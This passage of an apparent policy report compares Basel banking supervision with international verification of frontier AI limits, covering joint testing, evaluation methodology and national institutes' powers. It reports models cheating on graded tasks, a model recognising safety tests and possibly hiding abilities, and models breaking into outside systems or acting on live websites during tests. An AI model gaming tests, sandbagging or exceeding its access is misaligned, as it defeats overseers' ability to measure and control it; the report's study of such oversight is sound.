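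Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants tested whether safeguards held in each language and how well the models refused harmful requests. They also assessed the evaluators that marked the answers, and wrote common guidelines for translation and marking. Without such guidelines, two countries' results could differ because of how the tests were translated.

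The third exercise, in July 2025, tested abilities closer to those a limit might cover. The network's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) describes tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. Participants tested two models in nine languages, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. Agents are harder to compare than models that answer single questions, because a small difference in the tools or environment at one step can change every later step. Again, the participants cared more about method than scores. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

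Nine members took part in that exercise, but the United States did not. Its absence matters because many of the models a limit would cover come from American companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise. The work so far is closer to calibrating instruments than to checking compliance, because the participants did not set out to decide whether a model had crossed an agreed line.

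### Common guidance, and who would write the standard

The network has since moved towards written guidance. In February 2026 it published a consensus document on automated evaluations that also raised open questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a fuller guide to best practice that followed at a meeting in Seoul later that year. The guide covers how to define a test's purpose, choose questions, make results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and keep logs and trace errors. The first exercise had problems with comparability, and the guide addresses both the settings used to generate answers and the criteria for marking them.

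The guide is voluntary advice for independent testers, and it does not define what score is too high. It could still help a great deal, because a limit could refer to it the way national banking rules refer to the Basel standards.

Some members also worked on the open questions separately. Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole system, including the tools around a model, and not just the model. Canada's argued for as much openness about methods as possible, with exceptions for dangerous details and for material that could end up in a model's training data. A limit would make the second exception more awkward, because an authority abroad needs the questions to repeat a test, but a model that has already seen them can pass without having the ability, or learn to avoid showing it.

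Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, suggested that like-minded countries were best placed to set safety thresholds and testing standards, because these reflect a country's values and appetite for risk. She saw the United States and China as better suited to agreeing on processes, such as plans for responding to incidents. This is sensible advice for writing standards quickly, but it helps less with a limit on frontier AI, which would have to bind developers in both countries and so needs a threshold that both accept.

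### One model, three results

One scoring choice can greatly change a test result. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In a June 2026 post, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

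Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the marking program. A tester could count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. Counting it as a success produces a higher figure than counting it as a failure. More than one of these choices is defensible, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task but may have shown a different ability that a regulator should worry about.

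METR did not regard the figures as robust, and they are not three equally good estimates. But if an agreement had set a limit at 40 hours without a rule on cheating, one authority could have passed the model at 11.3 hours and another could have failed it at 71. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. In the Basel Committee's exercise on shared borrowers, the figures ranged from 7.8% to 11.8%, and the Committee considered that spread large enough to need further work.

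### Models that recognise a test

A written rule could specify how to score cheating, but a model that behaves differently because it is being tested is harder to deal with. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes written, during a safety test, that it suspected it was being tested. If a model holds back on a test of dangerous abilities, the result will be too low. Training that rewards good behaviour in tests could cause this even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

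The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a closer parallel than bank portfolios. A bank may choose a risk model that makes its loans look safer, but the borrowers do not become safer when a supervisor looks at the file. Volkswagen's software detected official tests and reduced the cars' exhaust fumes while the tests lasted, which researchers exposed by measuring cars on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to make tests more like ordinary use, or to study records of what a model does after release, though those records would come too late for a limit meant to keep dangerous models from reaching the public.

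This also complicates the case for a common test. If ten institutes use the same method and a model recognises it, all ten will get the same wrong result. The Basel Committee warned of a similar problem in 2013, saying that some diversity in how banks manage risk is desirable because uniform behaviour could itself cause instability. AI authorities could agree on the threshold and the marking rules while each keeping some tasks private and different from the others', though this would make their results somewhat less comparable.

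The output floor suggests another partial answer. Governments could use a compute count to limit how far good test results reduce a developer's duties. A developer whose model took more than a set number of operations to train would have to meet basic security and notification duties whatever the tests showed, and good results could relax only its other duties. This would protect against a large model that hides its abilities, but not against a small one that turns out to be dangerous. Governments would have to revise the number regularly, since developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of training compute.

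## Turning an agreed limit into national law

A standard does not bind any company until a country makes it law, even if every authority measures it the same way. A bank in Toronto, for example, must follow Canadian rules, and if those rules leave out the latest Basel standard, the bank has no legal duty to meet it.

### The deadline of January 2023

The Basel Committee published the last large part of Basel III, including the output floor, in December 2017. In January 2019 it added final rules for market risk, the risk of losses on assets that banks hold for trading. Its members were to apply the whole package from January 2022. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the governors who oversee the Committee moved the date to 1 January 2023.

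The Committee cannot penalise a member that misses the date. Instead it keeps a public dashboard that shows in colour how far each member has got with each standard. The members supply the information themselves, and the Committee now leaves Russia out because its entry has not changed since September 2021. In its latest summary, the Basel Committee gave these figures for the end of September 2026, three years and nine months after the deadline:

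| Measure | Share of member jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Had published rules for the whole final package | Three quarters |
| Had the whole package in force | 47% |
| Had the output floor in force | About 85% |
| Had the new credit-risk and operational-risk standards in force | About 85% |
| Had the market-risk standard in force | More than 40% |

The market-risk standard is delaying most of the members that are behind, and only one more member brought it into force in the year to September 2026. The Committee expects members to have nearly finished implementation by the first half of 2027. The dashboard shows whether a member has adopted a rule, and separate reviews check whether the rule matches the standard.

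### The American rule

The United States is the most important of the late members. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators proposed a version of the final package that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 19%, according to *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (Roland, 2026). Parts of the proposal were stricter than the Basel text. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the work, explained in *The Next Steps on Capital* (2024) that regulators had set higher risk weights for mortgages and consumer loans to keep competition fair among domestic banks.

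The banks fought the plan in public. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks with more than $100 billion of assets, ran a "Stop Basel Endgame" advertising campaign, as National Mortgage News reported in *Banking industry goes on offensive against Basel III endgame proposal*. Industry groups also sent the regulators a letter accusing them of breaking the law on how agencies make rules, a claim they could later make in a lawsuit. An advertisement against the rules ran during an American football broadcast with nearly 20 million viewers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Fight Fed on NFL's Airwaves as Basel III Lobbying Heats Up* (2023). Williams and Campbell, in *'Unprecedented': Banks' lobbying blitz against capital rules*, described dozens of small-business owners touring Congress that November to argue that the rules would make it harder for them to borrow.

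A law firm counted 356 comment letters on the proposed capital standards and found that more than 97% opposed them or raised concerns, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Most public comments oppose proposed capital standards* (2024). Such letters mostly come from people with something to lose, so the count is a better measure of how well opponents organised than of public opinion. But the campaign also reached Congress, where Republicans and dozens of Democrats pressed the Fed to change the proposal.

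In September 2024 Barr announced that he would recommend a weaker version, which would raise requirements for the largest banks by 9%. Mortgage risk weights would fall to the Basel level, and banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion would be exempt from most of the changes. The regulators never finished this version. Barr gave up his supervisory post soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and Michelle Bowman replaced him.

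The regulators published new proposals in March 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated in a memo that the Basel part would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 1.4%. A separate proposal would lower requirements by 3.8% by cutting the surcharge on the biggest of these banks, whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Together, the two would cut requirements by 2.4%, or by 4.8% with planned changes to stress tests. Barr, who was still a governor of the Fed, voted against the package and called large reductions "unnecessary and unwise", as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026).

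By late 2026 the rule was still not final. An advocacy group had sued the Fed over how it drafted the proposals, and the Fed replied that the suit was premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). A later administration might still undo the final rule, and bank executives told Schroeder they wanted Democratic governors to support it to make that harder (*Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur*).

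### London and Brussels wait for Washington

The British authorities had planned to apply the final Basel rules from January 2026. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, delayed this until January 2027, saying it wanted a clearer view of what the United States would do.

The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the market-risk rules, first until 2026 and then until 2027. European lawmakers had given the European Commission the power to delay these rules if other large jurisdictions departed from the standard. The Commission used it twice to protect European banks that compete with American ones for trading business.

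Other countries' choices also influenced the United States. Barr's 2024 plan dropped a Basel rule on short-term loans that banks make against securities, partly because, he said, several other major jurisdictions had not adopted it. The Americans were waiting for others on one part of the standard while the British and Europeans were waiting for the Americans on another. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they kept the standard out of force for years.

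Even the final versions will differ. Unlike the British and European rules, the American proposal does not apply the output floor to market risk, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. Bloomberg Government found that American plans to depart from the standard were already prompting calls for similar relief in Europe.

These delays fit Simmons's account of the dominant market, but they also show its limits. The United States helped start the 1988 accord and led others to adopt it. With Basel III it led others to delay, but mainly on the trading rules, where large banks compete directly across borders. Most members put the new lending rules and the output floor into force without waiting, presumably because banks that lend to local households and firms compete less with American banks.

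A cap on training compute would be more like the trading rules, because the leading AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers almost everywhere. Other governments would therefore probably wait for the United States and China. The wait would also do more damage than it did in banking, because no earlier international limit would apply to AI developers in the meantime. American banks remained under earlier Basel rules throughout the dispute, and in *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects capital to stay well above its level before the 2008 crisis.

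### What the law already requires of AI developers

Several governments have put duties on frontier developers without any international agreement. The main ones are:

| Place | Who has the duties | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion | Pass a security assessment and register their algorithms | August 2023 |
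| European Union | Developers of models that regulators presume to pose a systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
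| South Korea | Developers of AI systems above 10^26 operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and monitor for incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | January 2027 |

Illinois has also legislated for frontier developers. The United Kingdom, which coordinates the institute network, has no frontier AI bill.

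The European, Korean and American state laws all use training compute to determine which developers they cover, and all require those developers to look for serious risks and address them. A company that prepares properly for one of these laws has done much of the work for the others. The laws still differ in details such as compute thresholds and reporting deadlines. After a serious incident, a developer would normally have 15 days to report to California but only 72 hours to report to New York.

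China's rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public, with close attention to the political content the service might produce. They may not cover a developer that trains a very powerful model and keeps it for internal use, although a limit on frontier AI would be meant to cover that case.

None of these laws sets a common limit. No government in the table forbids training runs above a certain size, and where the law requires a safety framework, the developer largely decides which abilities would be too dangerous and what it would do about them. Two companies could therefore both comply with California's law while setting different limits. An international agreement would still have to set the common limit, but it could use the existing duties to find out which developers are near it.

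In the United States, states impose the binding duties, and CAISI, a federal office, cannot impose any. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When the Federal Reserve accepts a standard in Basel, it can propose the domestic rule itself, though the rule may take a long time to finish. CAISI would have to persuade Congress or another agency to act, or hope that enough states did.

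The nearest thing to a common federal commitment is the accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The developers' accord has no legal force, but neither do the Basel standards, so this alone does not make it useless. Public authorities agreed to the Basel standards, and once they have written a standard into law, a bank cannot opt out. The accord contains promises by the companies themselves, which can drop them if a competitor pulls ahead, and no Chinese developer signed it. Still, it led the main American developers to agree on outside auditors within months of a series of serious incidents, far faster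 than any of the banking rules were agreed. Congress could later turn the same promises into legal duties.

### Deadlines, triggers and minimum standards

Governments that agreed on a limit would have to decide when each must adopt it and how much each could change it. The Basel Committee sets a single date for all its members. A date gives legislators something to work towards, lets companies plan, and lets outsiders see who is late. Experience since 2023 suggests that a date works well enough when members already want the rule, but does little to move a large member that has changed its mind. Members that keep to the date may then feel foolish.

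A trigger deals with this by delaying the rule until other members have adopted it too. Each legislature could pass its law early, knowing that its own companies would not be the only ones under the limit. But the trigger's conditions may never be met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China. Neither has ratified it, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was easier to bring into force. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions. It came into force in 2005 without the United States, which was then the largest emitter.

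A compute cap with a Kyoto-style trigger could take effect once countries with a given share of the world's AI computing capacity had adopted it. With a low threshold, the cap might start without the United States or China and miss most of the leading developers. A high threshold would let either country block the cap, though this matters less because each can already block an effective cap by declining to pass a law. It would also protect the countries that adopt the cap first.

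The EU's banking law sets a fixed start date for its rules, but the Commission may postpone some of them if other jurisdictions fall behind. An AI law with the same design would keep implementation moving while letting nervous governments delay. Its weakness is that governments will use the option to delay, as the Commission did.

Basel has a simpler rule on how much members may change. Its standards are minimums, and a country may be stricter. The same rule for AI would let the EU keep its broader duties and California keep its own reporting rules. It would also make agreement easier, since members would have to agree only on what the least willing of them would accept. But in the American case, once regulators went beyond the minimum, opponents at home could argue that foreign rivals would face looser rules, and the dispute also delayed the parts that everyone had agreed on.

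A minimum standard with a fixed deadline suits incident reporting and basic security, because these rules protect the country that adopts them even if nobody else does. That is probably why several governments have legislated without waiting. A cap on training compute puts the first country to adopt it at the greatest disadvantage, so a trigger that depends on both the United States and China makes more sense there, even though it may take years to be met.

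Whichever they chose, governments should avoid fixing the number in a statute that only a legislature can amend. If a frontier AI limit took as long to reach national law as the final part of Basel III, developers would have replaced the models it was written for many times. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission change its compute threshold without a new law. Even a regulator that can amend its own rule may leave a number unchanged for too long. The Federal Reserve adopted its surcharge on the biggest banks in 2015, and the formula has not kept up with economic growth. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would adjust it automatically for growth and inflation.

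## Giving national authorities the power to look inside companies

A law that caps training compute achieves little if the only evidence of how much compute a developer used comes from the developer. An outside body needs the legal right to inspect the developer's records. Bank supervisors had this right in their own countries before they began to cooperate internationally. Most AI institutes see only what companies choose to show them.

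### What a bank supervisor can do

The Basel Committee's 29 Core Principles describe what a competent bank supervisor should be able to do. Supervisors endorsed the current version at a conference in Basel in April 2024, and BIS's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) calls the principles the "de facto minimum standards" for bank supervision. BIS says they apply to all banks in all jurisdictions, whereas the Committee wrote the capital accord for internationally active banks. As with the Committee's other standards, a supervisor has these powers only if its own legislature grants them.

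Under the principles, a supervisor should be able to:

1. license banks, and turn down applicants whose owners, managers or plans look unsound;
2. demand any record, and question directors, managers and staff;
3. examine a bank on its own premises;
4. order it to correct a problem by a deadline;
5. restrict its business, for example by blocking new activities, acquisitions or dividends;
6. replace managers and directors, or bar them from banking;
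7. withdraw the licence, or recommend that another authority withdraw it.

The licence makes the other powers easier to use. Nobody may run a bank without one, so the supervisor has a complete list of the companies it must watch, and each of them could lose its licence.

The principles also protect the supervisor from its own government. The supervisor's head should serve a minimum term. The government should dismiss that person early only for reasons set out in law, and it should publish its reasons for the dismissal.

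### One examination, from notice to order

Suppose an American bank supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, has rapidly increased its lending to property developers. Some weeks before a visit, OCC examiners send the bank a letter listing records it must provide, such as loan files, board minutes, internal audit reports and the documents behind its risk models. On site, the examiners choose a sample of loans, read the files and grade each loan themselves. If the bank has graded a loan as sound but the examiners think the borrower will struggle to repay, they ask the loan officer to explain.

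Before they leave, the examiners go through their findings with the managers, who can correct factual mistakes. The board then receives a written report with a confidential rating and a list of problems to fix. Suppose the examiners conclude that the bank underestimates its losses on property loans, and give it six months to improve its estimates. If it does nothing, the OCC can issue a formal order that the courts will enforce, and can fine the bank for each day it disobeys. Most banks consent to such an order.

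An order can even limit a company's size. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The restriction lasted until June 2025. A regulator could similarly cap one developer's training compute, although compute would be harder to check than total assets, which banks already report every quarter.

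This kind of supervision takes a lot of people. The OCC employed roughly 3,500 in the early 2020s, and the banks it supervises pay for the agency through fees. At the largest banks, examiners work on site year-round. Thomas Curry, who then headed the agency, told senators in 2012 that it had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase.

That same year, traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on positions whose danger the examiners had not recognised. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had left data on those positions out of some of its regular reports to the OCC. At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, examiners had seen many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led.

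### What the AI institutes can do

The table compares the AI institutes on the powers that matter most for checking a limit. The last column lists powers that other authorities in the same country hold.

| Institute | Demand records | Test a model without consent | Order a fix or stop a release | Fine a developer | Powers elsewhere in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISI | No | No | No | No | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel documents and testimony; the Commerce Department can use export controls |
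| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No | No frontier AI law |
| European Union: AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | National authorities supervise most AI systems built on the models |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | No | The government can investigate and give advice, without penalties |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | No | The science ministry can demand documents, inspect premises, order corrections and impose small fines |
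| Canada: AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | No | No general AI law |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | No | No general AI law |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | No | No | No | No | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies can inspect providers and demand changes |

None of these bodies can license a developer or remove its managers. Most are still purely technical, as Araujo and colleagues described them in 2024.

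South Korea's institute has no powers of its own, but the ministry that runs the country's AI law has several. The ministry's fines, however, are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000. To verify a limit, a network could therefore ask South Korea to send the ministry as well as the institute, or the institute could do the technical work under the ministry's authority.

China has a similar split on a larger scale. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the Chinese government has a great deal of power over technology companies but spreads it across the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission and others, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot require a company to show them its most advanced models or internal logs. The association in the table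 is a group of universities and research institutes formed in 2025. Officials have visited Chinese developers to discuss limiting the release of their strongest models, so the government may intend to use its powers more directly. A foreign partner would still have to work out which agency to deal with.

### The American institute

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. A loan from a federal technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million. Michael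 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector.

The Trump administration has also interfered with CAISI's work. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The administration faced few obstacles because Congress has never written CAISI's responsibilities into law.

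The US government can still block a model, but when it did so in 2026, the people with that power were not the ones who knew most about the model. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the decision, which presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

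The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, has also opened an investigation into several AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expected it to compel executives to testify and produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). But the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices. It might pursue a developer that lied to customers about respecting a compute cap, but it would have a weaker case against one that exceeded the cap without making any public claims.

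On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* noted that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance under this framework.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The full House appears not to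 have voted on the bill by early December.

A broader AI bill would provide $100 million a year until 2029. Its sponsors hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expected them to take up AI but could not yet tell in what form. H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish and easier to staff, but developers could still refuse to give CAISI access.

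### Whether American developers must report incidents

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Its statement, however, mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement.

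The demand has no legal force of its own. No federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, as Delo pointed out, and the task force is not a regulator. Its head, Jay Clayton, seemed to accept this a week later. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that none existed yet.

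The task force was still working on national reporting standards when it met on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next twelve months, hoping that more companies would report them (Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg). Developers may still comply, since the same government decides on export controls and contracts.

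### The British institute

The UK institute has no statutory powers either, but it has far more resources. Delo put its budget at almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for CAISI, and Transformer reported that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff.

Companies seem to find the British institute's work useful. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute also has influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. A company that deals with the institute therefore has reason to think ministers will hear about it.

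The institute's weakness is its location. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford University figures that Delo cited. Even if Parliament gave the institute every power on the Basel list, most of the companies it would want to examine would still have their headquarters and main records abroad. The institute depends on their goodwill more than a bank supervisor in London depends on that of American banks, which need British permission to run a branch there.

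### The European exception

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel developers to cooperate. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

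The process begins with a request for documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. The request must include its legal basis and purpose, a deadline and a warning about possible fines. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and can request access to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, the Commission can limit a model's availability, take it off the market or recall it, a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

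The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the recipients included Chinese companies. No other member of the institute network could compel those companies to answer.

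Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's parallel rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If the same applies to models, the AI Office started with the less coercive kind of request.

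The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, because it considered the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate. When Hardwareluxx published *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty. Whether the Act applies is disputed, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

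The dispute matters for a limit on frontier AI because a compute cap or a containment rule applies mainly before release. The Act as adopted in 2024 covers documents and access to general-purpose models, but it gives the Commission no express right to enter the data centre where a developer trained one. European law could not grant that right for a data centre in Texas without American consent.

### Candour and compulsion

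The best argument for voluntary access is that people speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them. An honest incident report covers what failed, when the company found out and which engineers knew. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use all of this. Clayton has likewise said he wants "candid and comprehensive" talks with developers. Voluntary access is also quick to set up. The UK institute was testing models within months of its creation, whereas the EU took more than five years to get from a proposed law to powers it could enforce.

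Developers have sometimes disclosed incidents voluntarily. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. But CNA reported that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding at the end of November how, when and what to report.

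Requiring companies to report incidents would solve only part of this. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew. An outside examiner reading the logs might have found it sooner. Existing reporting laws also leave gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* noted that California officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met their threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

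The main objection to voluntary access is that the company can end it, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. A government can also interfere, as with the American request to withhold models from the UK institute. Losing access may be tolerable for research, where a missing model leaves a gap in the results. It is much worse for verification, because the companies that keep inviting testers in are probably the ones that comply.

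Bank supervision suggests that a regulator can demand records and still encourage companies to be candid. American law allows a bank to give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, and examination reports are confidential. A banker can therefore admit a mistake to the supervisor without handing evidence to everyone who might sue. An AI law could combine the same protection with a power to demand records. But secrecy also shields supervisors from criticism. The public learned about the supervisors' 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had collapsed.

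### The least a verifying institute would need

An institute could check whether developers are obeying a limit without having the power to remove managers or withdraw licences, but it would need some other way to know whom to examine. The law could require developers to notify the institute before they start a training run above a certain size, and could require data-centre operators to report customers who rent enough chips for such a run.

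The national authority would then need the power to demand records from both the developer and the data-centre operator, with penalties for false answers. To check a compute cap, it could compare the chips a developer says it used with the operator's records of the chips it supplied. In October, three US agencies published guidance that asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and, after an incident, to reconstruct what their agents did. Hoefer noted that these practices are voluntary, so a limit would have to make the logs compulsory to ensure that the records exist.

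To check whether a model crosses a capability threshold, the institute would need access to the model itself before release, with its safeguards switched off and for long enough to test it properly. This right of access would have to cover models that the developer uses only internally. Checking compliance with a containment rule requires the power to enter premises at short notice.

Someone must also be able to halt a training run or a release while a dispute is open, though this could be another authority acting on the institute's evidence. Several American proposals divide the work in this way:

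- The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access before release, for 30 days with a possible extension of another 30. Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
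- Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explained.

The last two would complicate enforcing an agreed limit, because a developer could far exceed a compute cap without anyone being able to prove that the model posed an imminent catastrophe. A bank supervisor can order a bank to meet its capital ratio without showing that it is about to fail, and an AI authority would similarly need the power to act on a breach alone.

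Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, an understaffed agency would lose by default whenever it ran out of time. Outside auditors could do some of the testing, and the White House accord already commits the main American developers to using them. But Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the bill, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The government would need at least enough experts of its own to check the auditors' work.

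The EU AI Office has the most of these powers, but its authority before release is disputed and it has no clear right to enter a data centre. The American and British institutes would need new legislation to gain any of them. The American legislation would also have to protect the institute's director from dismissal without cause and allow the institute to publish its results.

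## Passing findings across borders

An authority with every power on the Basel list can still see little outside its own country. If a developer has its head office in California and trains a model in Norway, the American authority can read the training records and the Norwegian one can count the chips, but neither can check compliance with a compute cap on its own. Securities regulators constantly face this problem because people can trade in one country through a broker in another, and they have the largest system for sharing evidence.

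### The securities regulators' memorandum

IOSCO's members exchange evidence under a 2002 Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding. A regulator that signs it can ask any other signatory for help without negotiating separate agreements. The memorandum is not legally binding and does not override national law, so before admitting a regulator, IOSCO checks that the regulator's national law allows it to meet the memorandum's commitments.

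IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the procedure, which usually takes several months:

1. The applicant answers nine questions about its powers and attaches the laws that grant them. It has to show, for example, that it can reconstruct a trade from brokers' and banks' records, find out who controls the company behind it, and help a foreign regulator even if nobody broke the law locally.
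2. One of seven verification teams, staffed by enforcement specialists from other members, questions the applicant and drafts a report, on which the applicant can comment.
3. A screening group drawn from existing signatories considers the report and makes a recommendation.
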